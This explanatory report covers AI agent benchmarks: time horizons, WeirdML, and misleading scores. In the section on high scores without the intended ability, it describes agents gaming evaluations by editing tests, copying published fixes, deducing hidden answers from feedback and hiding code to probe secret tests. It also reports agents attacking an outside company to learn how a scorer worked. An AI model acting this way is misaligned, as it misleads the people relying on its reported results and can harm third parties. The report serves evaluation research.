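These second-hand figures are plausible. Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, to a 40-hour week for Astra, released in September, is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the true value for Opus 4.6 could be anything from 5 to 66 hours, and the two figures come from different task sets. Newsroom America also says the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so the highest values may still be hard to trust because too few times have been measured.

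### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Each doubling of a time horizon doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement, even though the unit is familiar. To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating the shape of the relationship from 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks.

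The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult than one that takes 3. Outside that range, the line was close to straight. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. On the flat stretch, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in the horizon. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's revised values for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, and most of the improvement came from the same models.

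Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² was 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's simple curve may be a good measure of general ability on its tasks but a less accurate measure of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

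Their result brings back part of the problem with units. An engineer knows what a 30-hour task is, but nobody knows yet whether going from 30 hours to 60 is as big a step for a model as going from 5 to 10. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. If difficulty stopped rising with length over some range of the new tasks, the horizon would rise sharply with little real improvement in the models.

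### WeirdML in human hours

Ihle applied the same idea to WeirdML, but used estimates from language models instead of timing people. He asked four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) how long a median AI researcher with no AI assistance would take to reach 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each of the 17 tasks. He gave each model the full task description, along with programs from earlier runs and their scores.

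The five thresholds turn a graded score into five pass/fail results. Suppose one of the four models estimates that reaching 25% on a task takes 30 minutes, reaching 50% takes two hours and reaching 70% takes a day. A run that scores 60% counts as a pass at 30 minutes and two hours, and a failure at one day. Ihle pooled such results across all tasks, runs and estimates, and fitted a logistic curve for each of his ten record-holding models.

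The 50% horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval: 3.8 to 5.8 months). Ihle calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, which accounts for the fact that pooling four estimates for every run makes the dataset look larger than it is.

The four models that estimated the human times often disagreed, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Ihle estimated the times for three tasks himself before looking at the models' answers. His estimates were about three times lower than theirs at the 25% threshold and eight times lower at 95%. He is fairly sure that the models overestimate at the high end, because a person with weeks to spend could look for shortcuts, such as working out how the data were made or labelling samples by hand.

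When Ihle corrected the models' estimates using his own, all the horizons fell by a factor of three to eight and the doubling time became 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8). Opus 4.6 would then have a horizon of roughly 5 to 13 hours. This is close to METR's figure for the same model, but Ihle thinks the match is probably a coincidence.

Ihle also fitted GPT-5's results separately for low, medium and high thresholds, which raised a problem with the method itself. If human time measured difficulty properly, all three fits would give about the same horizon, but the higher thresholds gave shorter ones. Two tasks might each take a person a day, one because it requires a lot of routine code and the other because it requires one clever idea. The model can write the routine code quickly but may never produce the idea. Correcting the times with Ihle's estimates made the differences between thresholds larger.

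Ihle's estimates also assume a researcher who is better equipped than the model. This imaginary researcher can open the training data and run experiments for as long as necessary, which a model in regular WeirdML can't do.

### Why the trends agree when the values don't

METR and Ihle put the same models at very different horizons.

| | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
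| METR's tasks | 3.5 minutes | About 12 hours | 7.7 |
| WeirdML | About 24 minutes | About 38 hours | 6.6 |
| WeirdML horizon as a multiple of METR's | About 7 | About 3 | |

A constant factor doesn't change a doubling time. If every human time in WeirdML were three times too long, every horizon would be too, and the number of doublings between two models would stay the same. The factor in the table falls from 7 to 3, but this amounts to only about one doubling in nearly three years, so the two rates remain similar.

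If long tasks are overestimated by a larger factor than short ones, the doubling time appears shorter than it is. For example, if the estimated time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.2, each true doubling of the horizon looks like 1.2 doublings, and a true doubling time of six months appears as five. Ihle's correction shortened the long times more than the short ones, and the doubling time rose from 4.8 months to 5.7.

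When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found that models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the paper's own tasks. Annotators estimated the human times for SWE-bench by imagining an engineer already familiar with the code, and their estimates for the easiest tasks were too low relative to the times of METR's contractors. These low estimates shortened the measured horizons of weaker models and made progress look faster.

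METR's doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 is the most suitable figure to compare with WeirdML because it covers nearly the same period. It falls well within Ihle's interval, while METR's figures for 2019 onwards and 2024 onwards both fall outside. This agreement suggests that the trend doesn't depend on METR's particular tasks, but the support is limited because both series follow many of the same models on software and machine learning tasks, and WeirdML has no measured human times.

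### Kwa's list of misreadings and limits

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, published a list of the method's limits and of ways people misread the time horizon. The horizon measures how much human work a task contains. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an AI can work on its own. METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

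A 50% horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that users can hand over every shorter task. Kwa points out that some work isn't worth automating unless the chance of success is above 98%, because failures do harm or results are hard to check. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily halve the human effort required either, because an agent that needs help half as often may run into more complicated problems that take longer to fix.

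An agent that passes half its runs on tasks of a given length can pass some of those tasks every time and fail others every time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of all pairings of a model and a task had the same result on every run, compared with the roughly 60% expected from METR's curve. A user who knows which kinds of task an agent can do may therefore get much better than 50% reliability, but repeating a failed task will often not help.

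Higher reliability is harder to measure. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of fake" because METR has too few tasks to fit it separately and reads it from the same two-parameter curve. A 99% horizon would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Some choices about how to time people affect all the horizons. METR uses geometric means, and ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed human attempts, since people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours would also lengthen the times.

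The choice of people matters more. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of professionals. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If that ratio held elsewhere, work that takes a contractor two hours would take a regular maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR advises readers to think of the person in its time estimates as a new employee or a freelancer.

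Kwa also warns against reading much into small differences, such as whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, because the error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The estimates also depend on how METR counts reward hacking, so GPT-5.6 Sol has three different values. Horizons vary by orders of magnitude between domains, and even research work inside an AI company can differ quite a lot from METR's tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

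Kwa stands by the long-run trend, in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every six or seven months. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and random errors in the human times hardly changed the result. He is less sure about the recent acceleration, because the human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates. If people systematically overestimate how long these tasks take, part of the 2025 speed-up comes from those overestimates.

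A horizon of months or years would be hard even to define. METR requires a task to be one connected piece of work, like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. It doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could divide them up. But people who work on something for three years normally talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, and METR's tasks include neither. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do such a project alone or only with the guidance a person would receive.

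## High scores without the intended ability

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work. They may have remembered the answer, found it in a file or passed tests that check too little. Time horizons and pass rates rest on the assumption that agents did the work, so a score that includes such passes is poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Four causes of a misleading score

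Suppose an agent has to repair a bug in a public software project, and hidden tests decide whether the repair works. The score can mislead for four reasons:

- The model may have seen the task in training. If the project's developers fixed the bug years ago, their fix may be in the training data, and the model can write it from memory. Researchers call this contamination.
- The answer or the grading material may be within reach during the run. The fix may be on the web or in the project's version history, or the hidden tests may be in a folder that the agent can open.
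- The verifier may be wrong. Tests that check too little accept faulty repairs, which makes the score too high. Tests that demand a particular function name reject sound repairs, which makes it too low.
- The agent may engage in reward hacking, meaning that it gets a high score by a route the designers did not intend. For example, it might edit the tests, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results.

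The causes overlap. For example, an agent that copies a fix from the version history is reward hacking by using an answer available in its environment. But the causes need different remedies. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using a fix it has memorised, and writing new tasks doesn't help if the agent can edit the tests.

A score can also mislead when the agent breaks no rule. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model, and people treat its scores as evidence of progress towards AI that improves itself. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 writes that the two best agents usually train the small model on published answers from stronger models. A company that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to copy from, so success with this method is weak evidence that AI could improve the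 best models.

### What feedback reveals about the verifier

Each round of feedback gives an agent information about the verifier as well as the task. In the fluid-dynamics task from *EdgeBench* where an agent worked out the hidden answers, the judge reported the size of the error for each value, which reveals much more than a pass or fail. If an agent guesses 0 and the error is 3, the hidden value is 3 or −3. If it then guesses 1 and the error is 2, the value must be 3, so two submissions are enough to find the answer without any physics.

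Feedback can also lead an agent to overfit to a quirk of the verifier. In another EdgeBench task, the agent programs a simulated two-legged robot to walk. An early version of the judge tested every submission on the same episode, using a single random seed. One agent's program scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The designers then switched to several hidden seeds.

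Agents may also cheat more after honest attempts fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Some tasks in real benchmarks are also impossible to pass honestly, because a faulty test rejects every correct answer.

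*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants detectable shortcuts in games. Three models often needed several games to discover a shortcut, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used the shortcuts in this experiment. A long run gives an agent more time to find a shortcut and more opportunities to benefit from it.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in 30 large programming tasks. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately, and hidden tests check the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many programs failed hidden ones. Further rounds of revision did not remove the gap between visible and hidden test results, and in several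 settings it grew.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because a program whose features don't work together may just have bugs. In at least one clear case of hacking, a 2,900-line "compiler" looked up the test inputs in a table. Whatever the cause, the visible score overstates how well the program works. Keeping the version with the best visible score doesn't reliably reduce the gap, since doing so produced the largest gap for the coding agent Codex, but not for OpenCode.

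Iteration doesn't make all four causes worse. More attempts don't add to what a model memorised in training. They can also compensate for a test that is too strict, as when Sonnet 4.6 read the missing function name in its feedback and passed on the second attempt.

### An audit of 2,385 traces

A trace is the record of what an agent did in one run. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published an audit in July of 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks. They define *protocol validity* as the condition that an agent must need the intended ability to earn its score. Their procedure has three steps:

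1. *Expose*: find out whether the benchmark gave the agent information or control that could raise the score without the intended ability.
2. *Exploit*: find out whether the agent used it.
3. *Mislead*: find out whether the grader gave credit for the result, so that the score overstates the ability.

Software picks out suspicious passages from each trace, GPT-5.5 judges them against the rules of the task, and further checks confirm that the evidence GPT-5.5 cites exists. A readable answer file doesn't make a score misleading if the agent never used it. However, a grading error can make a score misleading even when the agent exploits nothing. In WildClawBench, one agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave its empty submission full marks.

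The audit's results varied widely. On Frontier Science, a set of research tasks, 494 of 960 runs succeeded, but 331 of those 494 (67.0%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. Only 163 runs (17% of the 960) succeeded without a misleading score. In five other sets of traces, the audit found no problems.

These percentages don't show how common the problem is in agent benchmarks generally. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the researchers audited only traces that already looked suspicious. The audit also misses cases. In a hand-labelled sample of Frontier Science traces, it found 29 of 38 instances of copying.

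The AutoLab paper's detailed account shows only that 24 of the 36 tasks contained a shortcut, not that agents used it, although the paper's summary presents the figure as evidence of both shortcuts and reward hacking. In one of these tasks, the benchmark stored the expected results where the agent could read them, but the agent wrote a genuine program anyway.

To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, Shao and colleagues calculate

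G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Both run from 0 to 1. They found five cases with a usable comparison.

| Case | With the shortcut | Without it | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench: full marks for an empty summary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench: a loophole in the grading | – | – | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench: hidden answers calculated from feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
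| Working out causes from data that listed them in causal order | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: solutions copied from the source paper | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

The range of 0.45 to 1.00 describes only these cases, not agent benchmarks in general. Shao and colleagues could include a case only if someone had repaired the task, removed the shortcut or supplied another baseline, and people are most likely to do that after noticing a dramatic failure. EdgeBench's developers had already reported two of the cases, and Shao and colleagues built the causal one themselves to test their method. They don't use the gaps to draw conclusions about whole benchmarks.

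The shortcut's effect on a benchmark's average score also depends on how often agents use it. If 5% of runs gain 80 percentage points each, the average rises by only 4 percentage points.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Designers can find many flaws before they run any agent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns known problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the intended ability. It has *outcome validity* if the verifier reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had flaws in how they reported results.

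One of the flaws was in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse them, but the verifier checks only that the booking data stay the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of them and scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

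Other flaws make scores too low. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, included tasks on live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section broke, which lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

The counts of seven and ten don't measure how serious the flaws are. In WebArena, lenient answer matching inflated scores by at most 5.2 points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work, although no model was found to have done this. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, correcting the flaws that the checklist exposed reduced overestimation by 33 points.

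### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to public Python projects. After large early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

For the audit, published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the problems, was that the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests required features that were missing from the description.

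The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult, so it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would be only 2.7 points below it. The slow rise in scores over the last six months is therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

Memorisation can push scores beyond that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the original fix. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. OpenAI's evidence shows that several companies' models had memorised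 some tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Of the 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The tasks that the filter didn't flag were not reviewed this way, so more may be broken.

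Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, have tests or instructions that should block correct solutions. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of all tasks, so it must have passed some of that 25%. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered them or looked them up.

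*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest effort setting. It usually found the fix on the web and sometimes in the project's version history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

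An agent that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task without it. Tasks with retrieved fixes make up about 55% of the total (63% of 87.1%), but the score fell by only 14.1 points. If the whole fall came from those tasks, Opus 4.8 could still solve about three quarters of them without looking up the answer. That gives an average G of about 0.26, well below the range in Shao and colleagues' five cases.

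The effect on apparent progress can be larger. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8's lead over the older Opus 4.6 shrank by more than half, from 14.8 points in the standard environment to 6.0 in the restricted one. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes a private benchmark, but its own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, 20.7 points. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate web research, though that effect was probably small, since Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

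Training can teach a model the same shortcut. The AI company Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model's scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and the engineers found that it was copying solutions from the version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding similar copying.

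More capable models do not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models edited or evaded tests less than Sonnet 3.7 did, but GPT-5, the strongest model in their study, had the highest cheating rate. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found declining rates of cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models. It found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though it had only nine ambiguous problems. Opus 4.8's heavy use of published fixes suggests that a model family can improve in one respect and get worse in another.

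### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats often, its result can depend mainly on the scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some tasks, being able to submit more than once helped Sol cheat, because it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

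| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task eight times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing once. Its pass rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 88% if they count as successes. METR's time horizon estimates for strong models depend on a few long tasks, so the way cheating is counted can change them greatly.

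None of the three rules measures a model's true ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all data on several of the most informative long tasks, and an agent may cheat precisely on the tasks it finds hardest.

METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark results OpenAI had shared, to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. Counting the cheating as success would put it more than 20 times ahead.

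The cheating rate depends on the harness. METR notes that prompts and task instructions can affect it. Zhong and colleagues found that, on one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. A time horizon for a model like Sol therefore also depends on how firmly the instructions discourage cheating.

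The harm can extend beyond the score. According to METR's August investigation, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct protection is to grade the work where the agent can't reach the grader, as EdgeBench does with its separate judge. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, runs its own clean copy of the code and tests. Reviewers found attempts to exploit the benchmark in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, but eight of the 38 runs earned some credit by other means. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

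An isolated judge still reveals information through its feedback. Limiting the detail of the feedback and the number of submissions, as EdgeBench does, has a serious drawback in an iterative benchmark, because models often need detailed feedback to improve. Zhong and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores, but an agent could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

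SpecBench avoids part of this trade-off by using one set of tests for feedback and a separate, hidden set for the final score. This requires more tests, and both sets have to check the same requirements, or a program that doesn't exploit the feedback tests will still fail the hidden ones.

Private tasks protect against memorised and published answers, but they are expensive because experts have to write them. Choosing new tasks because current models fail them also distorts the scores, as shash42 shows with an extreme case. Suppose a model solves 70% of a pool of tasks, and the designers keep only the 30% it failed. The model scores 0% at launch. If its failures were purely due to chance, an equally good model would score 70% on the same tasks, and the chart would show a 70-point gain with no improvement in ability. Real failures are only partly due to chance, so the effect is smaller, but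 it still makes early progress look faster than it is.

Blocking web access keeps models from finding published answers, but it makes the test less realistic, since programmers look things up all the time. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) took a narrower approach after finding that all four of its agentic benchmarks were open to cheating. It removed the leaked version histories, then searched the traces for copied solutions, and found no significant reward hacking.

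Reviewing traces can catch what isolation misses, but it takes a lot of work and still misses many cases. For OWE-Bench, language models read every run, and people checked each finding they counted. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programs but only 42% to 65% on larger projects.

Some shortcuts look like good programming. Shao and colleagues constructed one case in which a timing test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its measurement. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and then returned them in about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is a normal way to speed up a program, so a reviewer would recognise the problem only if they knew that the test reused its inputs.

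Running the same model again with the shortcut removed shows how much the shortcut raised its score, but it roughly doubles the cost of the evaluation. The comparison may also need repeating for each new model. Cursor's restrictions made almost no difference to Opus 4.6's score but lowered Opus 4.8's by 14 points, so testing only Opus 4.6 would have suggested that the standard environment was safe.

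## From one score to a claim about agent competence

Suppose a model scores 60% on WeirdML and nobody finds any cheating in its runs. People might use that score to support any of these claims, each broader than the last:

- The model averaged 60% in these particular runs.
- It would average about 60% on the same 17 tasks if someone tested it again.
- It would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind.
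- It is good at using feedback to improve its work.
- It can do real work on its own.

Each claim needs evidence that the previous one doesn't. For example, a model may be almost certain to score about 60% again on the same benchmark but still be no use to a company that wants an agent to maintain its software.

### New runs and new tasks

The 95% intervals in *WeirdML* cover only the variation between runs, so they support the claim about the same 17 tasks but not the claim about new ones. The margins of error for these two claims can differ greatly. Suppose the model's results on any one task have a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. With five runs on each of the 17 tasks, the average of all 85 runs has a standard error of 15/√85, or about 1.6 points, so the 95% margin for the same 17 tasks is about 3 points either way.

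Suppose that the model's average scores on the 17 tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, because some tasks are easy for it and others very hard. If the 17 are a random sample of all tasks of this kind, the standard error is 25/√17, or about 6.1 points. The 95% margin is about 12 points either way, so the model's true average on such tasks could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. A prediction for a new set of 17 tasks would have a margin of about 17 points, because the new set is also a sample.

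Even unlimited runs on each task would reduce the margin only from 11.9 points to 11.4. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks. These standard deviations are illustrative, and the spread between tasks is probably smaller for the leading models because their scores have less room to vary near the top of the scale.

A benchmark with thousands of questions can still cover only a few kinds of task. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes KAMI, a benchmark of routine office jobs such as organising files and querying databases. Most models answer 4,560 questions, but these come from just 19 templates, each filled in with 30 sets of random values and run eight times. If every question were an independent sample, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of 1.3 points. But if scores on the templates had a standard deviation of 25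 points, the margin of error for new kinds of job would be about 11 points.

Kwa and colleagues deal with this by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task when they calculate error bars for a time horizon. This accounts for the fact that ten variants of one problem are weaker evidence about new problems than ten unrelated ones. The procedure still assumes that the new tasks come from the same pool as the old ones. WeirdML's developer chose tasks that seemed unusual and solvable, not a random sample from a known population, so 12 points is a minimum for anyone predicting results on tasks that somebody else has chosen.

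### Passing once and passing every time

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. To measure this, τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k, which is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@K, by contrast, requires only one success in K attempts.

If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k for that task is p^k, which falls as the number of runs k grows, while pass@k rises.

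| Chance of success in each run | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 17% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs has less than a 50% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed in 98.7% of its runs.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, researchers can estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k runs picked at random from the n all succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 126/252, or 50%.

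The average success rate isn't enough to calculate a benchmark's pass^k. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of passing each task, while another always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. Nguyen and Fithian found that most model-task pairs had the same result on every run, which suggests that real agents are often closer to the second case.

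That helps someone who wants an agent to produce the same report every morning, because a few trial runs will show whether it can. It doesn't help someone with eight different jobs picked at random, because both agents have the same 43% chance of completing all eight.

Consistency is hard to measure. Roig tests most models eight times to see how much their overall accuracy varies, and calculates that eight runs leave an uncertainty of about 27% in the standard deviation. One model can therefore look noticeably steadier than another by chance.

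### Clear feedback and messy tasks

A model has to gain more from feedback than from independent attempts to show skill at using feedback. Even a large gain would only show skill with the feedback that the benchmark gives, and feedback at work is rarely as clear as WeirdML's exact accuracy figures.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks that take people the same time, models did worse on the messier ones. In the transcripts, agents seemed to struggle most when there was no clear feedback loop or when they had to find relevant information themselves.

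Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, with no apparent plateau on the messier ones. Scores on tidy tasks may therefore be a fair guide to the pace of progress but overstate what a model can do at any one time. The evidence is limited because the models date from early 2025 or before and a program could score every task. Even the messiest tasks were probably tidier than much office work.

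MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, gives an idea of what agents can do at the other extreme. The agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, without seeing the source code. It can run the original program any number of times, so it can check almost any guess about the program's behavior. In early experiments, agents rebuilt a tool that converts Markdown, a simple text format, into web pages and originally had about 16,000 lines of code. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work, guesses that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same, although he calls this extremely speculative.

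Adamczewski thinks agents can keep working for so long because the task is specified precisely enough for them to track their progress. The experiments don't test this explanation. Testing it would require giving agents the same programs with vaguer documentation or fewer chances to check their work. The experiments do support a claim about long programming jobs in which the agent can look up the right answer to any question, but many jobs of the same length have requirements that only the customer knows and hasn't written down.

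### Time horizons outside software

Testing models on a different kind of work can change the result far more than testing them on a new set of similar tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published results on nine existing benchmarks. For software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

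Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* illustrates the gap with OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of them, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems at that time scored a little over 40%. Models that could often complete an hour of programming therefore failed more than half of these tasks, which typically took people less than two minutes. METR reports that OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Lacking one skill can evidently sharply lower an agent's results in a whole domain, however well it plans or uses feedback.

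A 40- to 100-fold gap between the horizons equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would be 21 to 27 months behind software, which agrees with METR's description of it as about two years behind. The ratio would stay the same as long as both horizons doubled at the same rate, even if agents became much better at both kinds of task.

These figures are rough and describe models from early 2025. For some benchmarks, including OSWorld, METR had only an overall score for each model, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks and worked out the horizon that would produce the published score. If the true curve is flatter or steeper, the estimate could be far off.

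Some domains didn't fit the pattern. Tesla's self-driving system was improving with a doubling time of about 20 months. Video length had so little effect on the difficulty of questions about videos that METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon. Models answered most questions about hour-long videos correctly, but that doesn't mean they could do an hour of other work.

The choice of domains also makes scores higher than they would be for work in general. Designers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can train models on the same kind of task. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

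### Passing the tests and passing review

Even within software, passing a benchmark's tests is a lower standard than having the work accepted. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points).

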